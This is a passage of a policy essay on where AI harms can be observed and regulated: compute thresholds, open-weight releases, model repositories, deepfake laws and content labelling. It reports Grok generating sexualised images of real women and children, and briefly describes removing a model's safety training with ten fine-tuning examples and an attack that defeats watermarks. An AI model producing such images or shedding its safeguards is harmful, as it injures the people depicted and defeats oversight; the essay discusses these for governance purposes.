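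"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres networked to work as a unit count as one, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by splitting the machines between buildings. A customer renting just under the limit and running the chips at 40% of full speed would need about a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

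Because the chip supply chain is concentrated, the US can put this duty on a data centre in Malaysia whose operator wants American chips. But the duty concerns who owns the customer and has little to do with what the customer is training. An American company could rent ten times as many chips to train a hazardous model and the rule would not apply. The use of the chips matters in one case, because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what people see. To apply the exemption, a data centre has to know what its customer's chips are doing, which a billing record doesn't show. It will presumably have to rely on the customer's word or look more closely.

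The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which also targets the remote use of restricted technology, according to International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026). The Cloud Security Act, introduced in Congress in June, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The government would still depend on companies to report customers they may not want to lose. The EU's AI Act places its compute-based duties on the model's developer rather than on the company that rents out the machines.

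### Large training runs and dangerous ones

Compute records show that someone is training a large model, but not whether the model will do harm. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that limits on chips constrain medical research and climate modelling as much as weapons development. This is a serious objection to using compute to decide what to forbid, but a weaker one to using it to decide whom to examine, as the EU does. The developer of a harmless model that crosses 10^25 FLOP has to pay for an evaluation, but anybody who can afford that much training can probably afford the evaluation too.

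Dangerous models that stay below the threshold are a bigger problem, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Rahman cites an estimate that the efficiency of training methods triples each year. If that continued, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three, which is below even the European threshold. A legislature that fixes a number in law would have to keep lowering it to cover models with the same abilities, and each reduction would subject more developers to the rules.

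*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes three ways in which a model's abilities now depend on what happens after training. Users can apply more computing to each answer, letting the model reason for longer or try many times. Developers can connect a modest model to tools and a memory so that it acts as an agent. Engineers can compress a model until it runs on a home computer. Ansari suggests that a task needing 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 when it can make repeated attempts, though these figures are illustrative, not measured. Ansari also finds that the EU Act, the revoked US order and Britain's emerging code of practice contain no duty tied to computing at the time of use.

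Heavy computing when a model is used still requires chips in data centres, so it remains visible, but it is hard to interpret. When a cloud company sees a customer running a model on thousands of chips, the customer may be offering a popular homework helper. Finding out what the model is being used for requires some monitoring of users' requests, which intrudes on their privacy much more than counting chips does.

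The revoked US order tried to address narrower dangers by setting a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A hundred H100s running at 40% of full speed could reach that in about a month. Satellites and electricity meters are of little use for detecting training runs of this size, so regulators would depend almost entirely on records from chip sellers and cloud companies.

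The physical signals are also weaker if a developer spreads its machines across several sites. Using a simulation, Rahman finds that developers could undercut rules based on cluster size through distributed training, which splits one training run across separate sites. The hardware would cost about $31 million to reach the EU threshold and $3.8 billion to reach California's. However, the largest published run using the family of methods he studied reached 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU threshold.

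Rahman recommends a chip register with location checks, rewards for whistleblowers, inspections at short notice, and registration rules that count a cluster's memory as well as its speed. He rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private developers, because a scattered operation needs many workers and any of them might report it. He considers them weak against foreign governments, whose staff the programmes can't reach. The US Senate has passed a bill that would reward people who report illegal chip exports, and Rahman would extend the idea to unauthorised training. He also expects financial investigators to notice purchases on this scale. He rejects monitoring internet traffic because he thinks it would catch almost nobody, and capping internet speeds because it would burden everyone else.

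These measures would make large training runs observable again, but at a higher cost. The regulator would rely less on the size of the building and more on informants, accounts and surprise visits, much as investigators do with other hidden business activity.

Strict rules can also push developers to cloud companies in other jurisdictions, and lead governments to pay for their own chips and data centres to escape American oversight. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that DeepSeek's efficient methods may partly result from Chinese companies' limited access to chips. If so, chip controls encouraged progress that makes compute a poorer guide to how dangerous a model is.

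### Harms this stage cannot reach

Duties on compute are useless against sexual images made without consent. The student in the earlier example never rents a chip or uses a noticeable amount of power. The same is true of someone who makes child sexual abuse material on a private computer, or a fraudster who imitates someone's voice with a small model. Each of these models came from a training run, but a regulator who had observed that run would have learned nothing about the person now using the model.

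Compute is just as poor a guide to harms that depend on the setting. If an employer uses a model to reject job applicants unfairly and to write its newsletter, the chips do much the same work in both cases. A small, simple program can also discriminate as badly as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

A government could reach home users by lowering the threshold for registering chips, but it would then have to register ordinary gaming computers. Sastry and colleagues advise governments not to regulate small-scale computing, partly to protect personal privacy.

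## What can be seen when model weights are published and hosted?

The student in the earlier example did not need a data centre because somebody else had trained the image model and put it online, where anyone could see it. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI posted the weights of its language model Kimi K3 on Hugging Face with a technical report, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Moonshot had announced the release in advance and wanted credit for it. A regulator could find out who had published what without satellite images or informants.

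A regulator can see much less after a model's weights are published. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Publication is therefore the last point at which one known company decides whether everyone else gets the weights.

Occasionally a model's weights become public without the developer choosing to publish them. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had leaked them to the public. This is the exception for large models, since most developers who publish want people to know it.

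### Duties before and after release

| Duty | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous abilities | A bad result can delay or stop the release | Anyone can test, but a bad result can't stop the copies |
| Filter the training data | The developer can leave out hazardous material | Other people can train the model on that material |
| Document the model | The developer can describe its training and tests | The developer can correct the page, but copies travel without it |
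| Monitor use | Possible if the developer hosts the model | Impossible for copies on private machines |
| Repair safeguards | The developer can retrain the model | The repair reaches only people who download the new version |
| Recall the model | The developer can switch off a hosted version | Impossible |

Özcan and colleagues report that the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI encourages open-weight developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on their models, because misuse is so difficult to monitor after release.

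Government testers do not always get to evaluate a model before its release. In July the UK's AI Security Institute planned to run its usual cyber evaluations on Kimi K3 once the weights were public, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The US standards agency NIST published a preliminary estimate of the model's hacking ability based on one benchmark of 41 tasks, with a wider margin of error than for other models. Such results help defenders prepare, but they come too late to affect the decision to publish if the weights are already public.

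A law could create time for testing by requiring developers to host a model for a fixed period before publishing it. Moonshot already does something like this without being required to. According to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service on October 23 and promised the weights by November 4. Twelve days is short for a serious evaluation. Testers who can only send requests to a hosted model may also underestimate what people will do with a copy they can retrain.

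Safeguards that a developer builds into a model before release must also keep working afterward. Many developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this training is easy to undo. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. They used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, so hosted models can have the same weakness, but a host can at least inspect the examples and block the customer. If a developer instead filters dangerous material out of the training data, the model never learns it. Someone who wants the missing skill has to collect the material and train the model on it, which usually takes more work than undoing refusal training.

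Documentation is easy to check, which may be why there is plenty of it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim et al., 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, the page that describes a model, and 75.2% had fields about safety. Many of these fields contained only a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no account of what the developer had tested. A law that only required a safety section would change little for the three-quarters of these models that already have one.

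Only 21.2% of the 500 models had an acceptable use policy. Chae and colleagues doubt that such policies are legally binding, because most of the models carry permissive open-source licences that grant broad rights to use and modify them. These rights conflict with a list of forbidden uses. Even where a policy is binding, the developer usually cannot find out who is breaking it.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

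Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro so that the open release would not extend what freely available models can do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores from Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, released in July | 33.3% |
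| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor. Its score rose by 47.7 points, instead of the 57.2 it would have risen without the filtering, so the filtering removed about a sixth of the increase. The rest must have come from other parts of the training, probably those that made the model better at programming in general. If so, a developer can't filter out most of the hacking ability without also losing some of the programming ability customers want.

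An attacker who finds K3.1 Pro too weak can download DeepSeek's model instead. Moonshot kept K3.1 Pro below the level of capability already available, but if every developer follows that rule, the least careful one sets the level for all. This is an argument for a legal duty rather than voluntary restraint, provided the law reaches the least careful developer.

A regulator could check part of what Moonshot did. Anybody with the weights and enough chips can test how well the released model exploits software flaws. Outsiders can't see the training data or the version with the higher score, so they have to take the company's word for how much it removed. A duty to keep a published model below a certain score would be easier to verify than a duty to filter, but it would give developers a reason to train their models to do badly on that test.

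### What a repository's staff can see

Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes. Its staff can see a model's files, name, description and any example images, as well as which account uploaded it and often which earlier model the uploader adapted. They can also count downloads, but the count is a poor measure of use because one person may download a model repeatedly and a single download may supply many people.

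Uploaders write most of the descriptions of their models, and they know the repository's rules. Hawkins and colleagues examined models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a repository for image models that banned sexual depictions of real people. Of 34,439 such models, 4,998 were also tagged "sexy", but only 77 were tagged "nude" and 46 "nsfw" (not safe for work). Some uploaders were probably avoiding the words most likely to get a model removed. A search for only "nude" and "nsfw" would have missed nearly all the models tagged "sexy".

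Hugging Face also has a growing role in local inference. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) studies llama.cpp, a free program that Georgi Gerganov wrote in March 2023 to run Meta's LLaMA on ordinary processors. The program can store each weight in 4 bits, so a model with 7 billion weights takes up about 3.5 gigabytes and fits in a normal computer's memory. The popular programs Ollama and LM Studio rely on llama.cpp. Its founding team joined Hugging Face in February 2026.

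Hugging Face now stores the models, employs the core maintainers of the program that runs them, and benefits from tools that convert and download models directly from its site. Lee and colleagues think this nearly makes the company a point everyone has to pass through. Their evidence is mainly 7,681 accepted changes to the program's code, which show who does the engineering but not how many users depend on Hugging Face.

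Hugging Face has a lot of influence over what people do by default, but almost none over someone determined to do otherwise. If a legislature required the software to refuse any model without a safety report, for example, anyone could delete the check and distribute the result, because the code is open. Copies of the program and models that people already have would also keep working offline.

### Models made to depict real people

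The models that Hawkins and colleagues counted in the "Celebrity" category on Civitai had about 430 downloads on average. Some of the people depicted were not widely known; one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Uploads were still increasing when the count ended, with almost 2,400 new models in December 2024.

The researchers also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of two popular model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on both sites. They classed about 2,080 as deepfake models, 96% of which depicted women. Deepfake models made up 18% of the variants on Civitai and 4% on Hugging Face. The samples differ somewhat because the researchers used a different download cut-off for each site and, on Civitai, looked only at small add-on files. Hugging Face prohibited content depicting people without their explicit consent. Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people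 but did not clearly prohibit models that could make them, so an uploader could stay within its rules by choosing modest example images.

Civitai enforced a stricter rule about children. Hawkins and colleagues found no models there for making photorealistic images of minors. The site had reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material, and removing 5 to 10 models a month. Some such models may have gone undetected under innocuous names, but the contrast with 34,439 celebrity models suggests that a repository can exclude a category of model when it tries.

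The work would also have been less daunting than the total implies. All the celebrity models came from only 2,804 accounts, one of which had uploaded 975. About half the accounts had uploaded a single model each, so the other half, some 1,400 accounts, had uploaded about 96% of the collection. Civitai could have started by banning those accounts.

In May 2025 Civitai promised to remove all deepfakes of identifiable people. The Oxford Internet Institute welcomed the change in *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025). Payment companies had been pressing Civitai over its sexual content, and it lost its card processor the same month. This hurt because the site sells a virtual currency that users spend there and give to model makers as tips. New laws on intimate images added to the pressure. The institute's study had appeared only weeks earlier. The models had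 been publicly visible since November 2022, which made enforcement possible, but little happened until companies with power over Civitai's income objected.

### Takedown and mirrors

In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that Hugging Face was hosting more than 5,000 models of real people that had previously been on Civitai. That is about one in seven of the models in the earlier count, which suggests that most of them did not reappear on Hugging Face, the other large public site. However, the two figures come from different dates, and nobody knows how many more models went to private groups.

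A repository can automatically block exact copies of a removed file by computing its digital fingerprint and refusing any upload that matches. But converting a model to another format, compressing it or training it a little further changes the fingerprint, so staff then have to recognise the model by its name, its description or what it produces. On a file-sharing network such as BitTorrent, users send pieces of the file to one another, so there is no central store of files to clear.

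Copyright law, the usual basis for demanding a takedown, may not help a developer get leaked weights removed either. Chae and colleagues consider weights unlikely to qualify for copyright because the law protects human authorship, though no court has settled the question.

Takedown works best against new, casual users. Someone looking for a model of a classmate or a minor celebrity used to find it on Civitai in seconds, and now has to know where else to look or make one. Takedown doesn't affect people who already have a copy. With an average of 430 downloads per model, several hundred people could have one, and any of them could upload it again. Removing a model in the first hour is therefore far more effective than removing it after two years, which favours checking models as they arrive over waiting for complaints.

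### The 2026 dispute over restricting publication

Governments have argued more about whether developers should publish the weights of the most capable language models at all than about taking them down. Kimi K3 made this question urgent in July 2026. The model performed nearly as well as the best American ones at much lower cost, and the Trump administration considered acting against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The options included sanctions on Chinese companies accused of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

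More than 270 companies and organisations signed an open letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft published on its website. They argue that open weights lower costs, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They also argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that more researchers can find flaws when everyone can examine a model. They concede that developers lose control of weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. The signatories include Hugging Face, GitHub, Ollama and LM Studio, and a law on distributing models might impose duties on all four.

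Anthropic, which has published no open-weight models, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a company statement that he opposed a ban and regarded open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He also argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about criminals. He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable open or closed model, with exemptions for weaker models from start-ups and universities. (Alignment risks come from a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend.) Amodei doubts that wide access always favours defenders. He fears that a model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine would take years.

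Critics think this is effectively a ban, or at least suits Anthropic's business. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned that scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) argues that restrictions would push software developers around the world to build on Chinese models instead of American ones. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* cites research that found no evidence that open models are more vulnerable to misuse than closed ones.

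Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to examine the details of a testing rule closely, such as who pays, who runs the tests and where the exemption ends, but it doesn't show that the tests are unnecessary. The absence of evidence about misuse is also hard to interpret, because nobody can count misuse on private machines. Testing before release at least produces evidence while it can still affect the decision to release. Özcan and colleagues go further and propose tiers in which a developer may release a model more openly the more convincingly it has shown that the model is safe.

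The EU has no general ban on publishing model weights. Its AI Act exempts developers from some documentation duties if they publish a model under a free and open-source licence. The exemption ends if the model counts as a systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 FLOP. People who modify a model afterwards are harder to cover. Gomes points out that they take on a developer's duties only if the modification is significant, and that removing safeguards takes far too little computing to count as significant.

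China has not decided whether to restrict open-weight models, according to Webster (2026) in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for both openness and AI that remains secure and controllable. Webster infers that officials did not see Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, because they could have stopped its release but didn't. He doubts that fear of political dissent will lead them to restrict such models. Anyone who wants to reach a large Chinese audience has to use platforms that verify identities and monitor posts, so the government can tolerate models it can't monitor. He thinks a serious cyber threat to China's own interests is more likely to lead to a crackdown.

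### What export law can still reach

Export law shows how hosted and published models differ. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to make two hosted models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, available to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. The directive was crude, and lawyers have questioned whether using a hosted model counts as an export, but it took effect almost immediately. A similar letter about Kimi K3 would have left every downloaded copy working.

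US export rules also generally exclude software and technology that anyone can obtain freely, including on the open internet. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of the largest closed models but not published weights. The Trump administration abandoned it that May.

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if the government applies them at the right chokepoints, where somebody still holds what it wants to control: advanced chips, rented computing, unpublished weights and hosted services. The government can also punish the publisher with sanctions. These can cut a company off from American customers and suppliers, and the threat might influence its next release, but they can't retrieve weights already published. Sanctions work only on companies that publish under their own name and have something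 to lose in the United States.

### If foreign developers publish anyway

The main objection to any duty on publication is that developers abroad will ignore it. If American companies must test their models and hold some back, Chinese companies can release equivalents, and attackers will use those. According to Import AI, the UK's AI Security Institute found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Both recent open models in the comparison, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were Chinese.

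The objection is largely right about a purely American restriction, which would apply to few of the open models that matter most for hacking and would handicap the companies that obeyed it.

This argument is weaker against a duty on intermediaries, because foreign developers use American ones. Moonshot published Kimi K3 on Hugging Face, which is based in New York, and Congress could require repositories to refuse untested models from any country. Users could still go to a Chinese repository such as Alibaba's ModelScope, and determined attackers would, but many businesses might prefer a model that had passed the tests.

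The largest models also need a host. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion weights. Even at 4 bits each, they would take about 1,500 gigabytes just to store, which would fill the memory of 19 Nvidia H100 chips. Few people own that much hardware. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot itself had too little computing power for its customers and stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch. Publishing the weights let other companies serve the demand, and a regulator can put duties on the companies within its reach. An attacker with money could still rent two or three dozen chips without attracting attention, because the new US rule on remote access starts at roughly 760 chips. Duties on hosts also don't cover smaller models that people can run on their own hardware.

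Amodei responds that testing would have to be global, with China taking part. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because China would suffer from an engineered pandemic too. In the meantime, he would restrict China's access to chips so that its companies have less powerful models to publish. The evidence that this works is mixed at best. The White House has accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, and if the accusation is true, the controls did not stop the company from producing Kimi K3.

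The objection is also much weaker for deepfakes than for hacking. The two model families in the study by Hawkins and colleagues came from Stability AI, a British company, and Black Forest Labs, a German one. European governments had authority over both developers before they published their models, and Civitai was subject to American law throughout.

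## What can be seen when AI output reaches other people?

Many harms from AI first become visible when the output reaches someone else. Once the student in the earlier example posts the picture, the classmate and other users can report it.

Police found James Strahler of Ohio, the first person convicted under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, through the people he sent images to. He had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based models on his phone, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio, in *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. He sent sexual images to at least six women, and a fake video of one of them to her co-workers. Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reports that one woman went to the police after she and her mother received 31 calls and texts in nine days. Investigators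 later found about 2,400 more images and videos on his phone.

### What the content is and how somebody made it

Some rules on output depend on what the content is, such as a ban on publishing intimate pictures without consent. Others depend on whether someone used AI to make it. A victim can usually supply the facts needed to apply the first kind of rule, such as whether they consented. But often only the person who made the file knows whether they used AI, and that person may have good reason to lie.

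The method often makes little difference to the harm. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission, in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), faulted the company over millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Some used AI to impersonate public figures who had supposedly profited from an investment. The Commission suggests that Meta verify advertisers, make scams easier to report and exchange warnings with banks. None of its suggestions requires Meta to work out whether AI made an advertisement, and victims lose the same money either way. (The finding is preliminary, and Meta can still contest it.)

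How the content was made matters more when the harm comes from people mistaking a fabrication for a recording, as with a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe. A label could prevent some of that harm, but it would achieve very little on the classmate's picture.

### What the Take It Down Act requires

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime for individuals to "knowingly publish" an intimate image of an identifiable person through an online service, and it also places a duty on platforms. Creating an image isn't an offence under the Act, though threatening to publish one can be.

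For a fake image of an adult, which the Act calls a "digital forgery", prosecutors must show that:

- the person did not consent to publication;
- the person had not voluntarily exposed what it depicts in a public or commercial setting;
- the image is not a matter of public concern;
- the publisher intended harm, or the publication caused it.

The forgery must also look authentic to a reasonable person, so an obvious cartoon doesn't count. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of minors, the same as for publishing real images. When the image shows a minor, prosecutors must prove intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse sexual desire. Strahler's 15-year sentence also covered cyberstalking and obscene images of children.

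The platform's duty begins when the person depicted, or a representative, sends a written request. The request must include a signature, enough information to find the image, a brief good-faith statement that the person did not consent, and contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The platform doesn't have to decide whether the image is real or AI-generated.

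The duty covers public websites and apps that mainly host users' content, and sites that regularly publish such images. Email services and broadband providers are exempt. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, enforces the duty, and the Act does not let victims sue. NCOSE, which supports the law, therefore also backs a separate bill, the DEFIANCE Act, in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*. That bill would let victims sue people who distribute AI-generated images.

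An experiment from before the Act suggests that legal duties affect how platforms respond to reports. In 2024 Li Qiwei and colleagues at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X. They reported half as copyright violations, which carry legal consequences for a platform that ignores them, and the other half under X's own rule against nonconsensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within about a day and none of the others within three weeks. The test was small and covered one platform, but such a large gap is hard to explain without the threat of liability.

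### Enforcement since May 2026

The FTC began enforcing the removal duty on May 19, 2026, after reminding 15 large companies of it. It then warned 12 "nudify" sites, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes, that they appeared to have no process for removal requests. Each violation can cost up to $53,088. Officials can detect a missing process by visiting the site, but they can hardly learn of a missed deadline unless the victim tells them. The FTC asks victims to do so in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), published in September.

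No FTC lawsuit or fine appears to have followed by early December, so it is too early to say how much the duty has changed platforms' behaviour. Other authorities have acted against whole sites. In September the Manhattan District Attorney's Office announced court-ordered seizures of sites that had depicted 1,200 people without their consent (*Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026).

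Criminal cases have so far involved prolific offenders. Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) summarises a report by the news site Court Watch on three successful federal prosecutions, each of someone who had targeted several women. Court Watch doubted that the law would be as effective in isolated cases. The student who posts one picture is an isolated case, and the removal duty may help the classmate more than the criminal offence does.

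### Grok and X

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X could ask Grok, the chatbot built into the site, to alter photographs of real people, and it produced images of women and children undressed. Images could be made and published on the same platform, so X had the original photograph, the request, the account and the result. Many of the results were public.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of Grok's posts that Grok had produced 23,000 sexualised images that appeared to show children. Outsiders could make this estimate because the images were public. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) uses the figure to say that users generated and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but the group's category is broader than the legal one.

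X could also change Grok for all users at once. In January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Until then it had emphasised users' responsibility, warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it.

Regulators moved more slowly. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation in January that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of X's worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates in October. The European Commission is also investigating X, and in December Vergnolle described the case as an unfinished test of whether Europe can enforce its existing rules. Everyone could see what had happened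 within days, but regulators still have to establish what the company should have done and give it a chance to respond.

Some legislatures have responded by banning the tools. An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the first week of December. Minnesota passed its own ban, and Grok's developer, xAI, sued to block it in July. Masnick (2026) thinks people should shun such apps but calls Minnesota's law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional.

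### Labels for AI-generated content

Labelling laws try to make the use of AI observable by requiring the companies that run generators to mark their output.

| Law | Who must mark content | What platforms must do | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of generators add a machine-readable mark; people who use AI professionally to make deepfakes disclose it | No separate duty under this article | August 2, 2026; December 2, 2026 for marks from generators already on the market |
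| China's labelling measures | Generation services add visible labels and hidden ones in the file's data | Check for hidden labels and tell viewers | September 1, 2025 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Providers with over 1 million monthly users add hidden marks to images, video and audio, and offer a free detection tool | Large platforms show users any provenance data they find, from January 2027 | August 2, 2026 for providers |

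China's rules allow for uncertainty. A platform that finds a hidden label must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If it finds none but the uploader says AI was involved, it describes the content as possibly AI-generated. If it finds only other signs of AI generation, it describes the content as suspected of being AI-generated.

One of the two main kinds of hidden mark that companies use is a signed provenance record, a note attached to the file that gives its origin and edits. The record includes a digital fingerprint of the picture, and the company signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the company signed it and that the picture hasn't changed since. The signature is very hard to forge, but anyone can remove the record by taking a screenshot, which creates a new file without it.

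A watermark is part of the content itself. In a method for text that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the program uses each word to sort the possible next words into a "green" half and a "red" half, and nudges the model towards green ones. A reader notices nothing, but someone who knows the sorting rule can count the green words and calculate

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

Here T is the number of words and G the number of green ones. The score z measures how far G exceeds the number expected by chance. In 200 words written by a human, about 100 should be green. If 140 are, z is about 5.7, which would happen by chance about once in 130 million texts. If someone then rewrites half the passage, leaving 120 green words, the score falls to 2.8, which human writing reaches about once in 430 texts. A platform that treated a score of 2.8 as proof of AI authorship would wrongly flag over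 2,000 of every million human texts. Shorter passages are harder to identify, and many social media posts are far shorter than 200 words.

### Do the marks survive?

Good image watermarks can survive ordinary editing, but deliberate attacks can make them harder to detect. Pierre Fernandez and colleagues reported in 2023 that their method, Stable Signature, identified over 90% of images cropped to a tenth of the original, with fewer than one false alarm in a million. In 2025 Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner published UnMarker, an attack that reduced the detection rate of even the most resistant watermark they tested to 43%.

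Provenance records often fail because platforms discard or ignore them. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video carrying such a record to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description. California's 2027 duty addresses this failure, and a regulator could check compliance by repeating the newspaper's test.

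None of this does much about a person who runs an open-weight model at home. The original Stable Diffusion code added a watermark that users could switch off by deleting one line. From January 2027, California will also prohibit repositories from knowingly offering generators that don't mark their output, which may make such generators harder to find.

Detectors look for signs of AI in files without a mark. In 2025, Nuria Chandra and colleagues tested them on deepfakes that had circulated on social media in 2024. On a standard measure of performance, open-source detectors scored 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older test collections. The best commercial systems did better but did not match human forensic analysts. Generators have improved since, so these results may not hold today.

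Even a good detector produces many false positives when most content is genuine. Suppose 100,000 of a million pictures are AI-generated, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 90,000 AI pictures and 45,000 genuine ones, so a third of the pictures it flags are genuine. That may be good enough to choose which pictures a person should examine, but it is a poor basis for automatic removal or a fine.

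Labelling mistakes can also help liars. Curl and Rozenshtein describe a "liar's dividend", in which public worry about fakes makes it easier to dismiss authentic material. Wrongly labelling a real recording as AI-generated would add to this problem. Viewers who get used to labels may also trust an unlabelled fake more than they should.

### Removing too much

The Take It Down Act gives platforms a strong reason to remove lawful images. Failing to remove an unlawful image can cost a platform $53,088, while the Act protects it from liability for removing a lawful one in good faith. If deleting a lawful image costs the platform $1 in lost business, deletion is cheaper whenever the request has more than about a 1 in 53,000 chance of being valid. Even if the FTC penalised only one failure in a thousand, the threshold would be about 2%.

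The removal duty may also cover more than the crime does. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), published on Eric Goldman's blog, makes this criticism, and the Act's text supports it. The exception for matters of public concern appears in the criminal offence but not in the removal section. A newspaper could publish an intimate image that exposes a politician's misconduct without committing the crime, and a platform might still have to remove it at the politician's request. The Act provides no procedure for the person who posted the image to object.

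Nobody knows how often wrongful removals happen under the Act, which doesn't require platforms to publish the removal requests they receive or their refusals. A 2004 experiment gives some reason for concern. The Dutch campaign group Bits of Freedom put a nineteenth-century text, long out of copyright, on ten internet providers' servers and sent the providers false copyright complaints, and seven of them removed the text.

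Defenders of the Act see fast removal as its main benefit. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in the FTC (2026) announcement that the Act gives the public, especially children, "recourse against digital exploitation and extortion". A platform can restore a picture it removed by mistake, but it can't retrieve the copies strangers made while it checked. The signature and good-faith statement also mean that people who make false claims risk consequences. These are good reasons to remove a picture before checking the claim, but not to deny the uploader any way to object afterwards. A right to appeal and published figures on removals would place little burden on victims.

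### Election deepfakes in court

According to Curl and Rozenshtein, more than half of US states have laws that ban deceptive AI-generated campaign media or require disclaimers on it. Federal courts have blocked two of these laws, California's in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) and Hawaii's in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (January 2026), because the laws could discourage protected speech such as parody and satire.

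Christopher Kohls made a parody campaign advertisement with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. California's law allowed satire if it carried a label, but the lettering had to be so large that the label would have filled his video's screen. The judge suspended nearly all of the law, leaving in force only a requirement to disclose manipulation in audio-only material. In 2025 he also struck down a companion law that made large platforms remove or label election deepfakes, because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from most liability for what users post. The companion law applied to highly visible companies, but it failed for reasons unrelated to detection.

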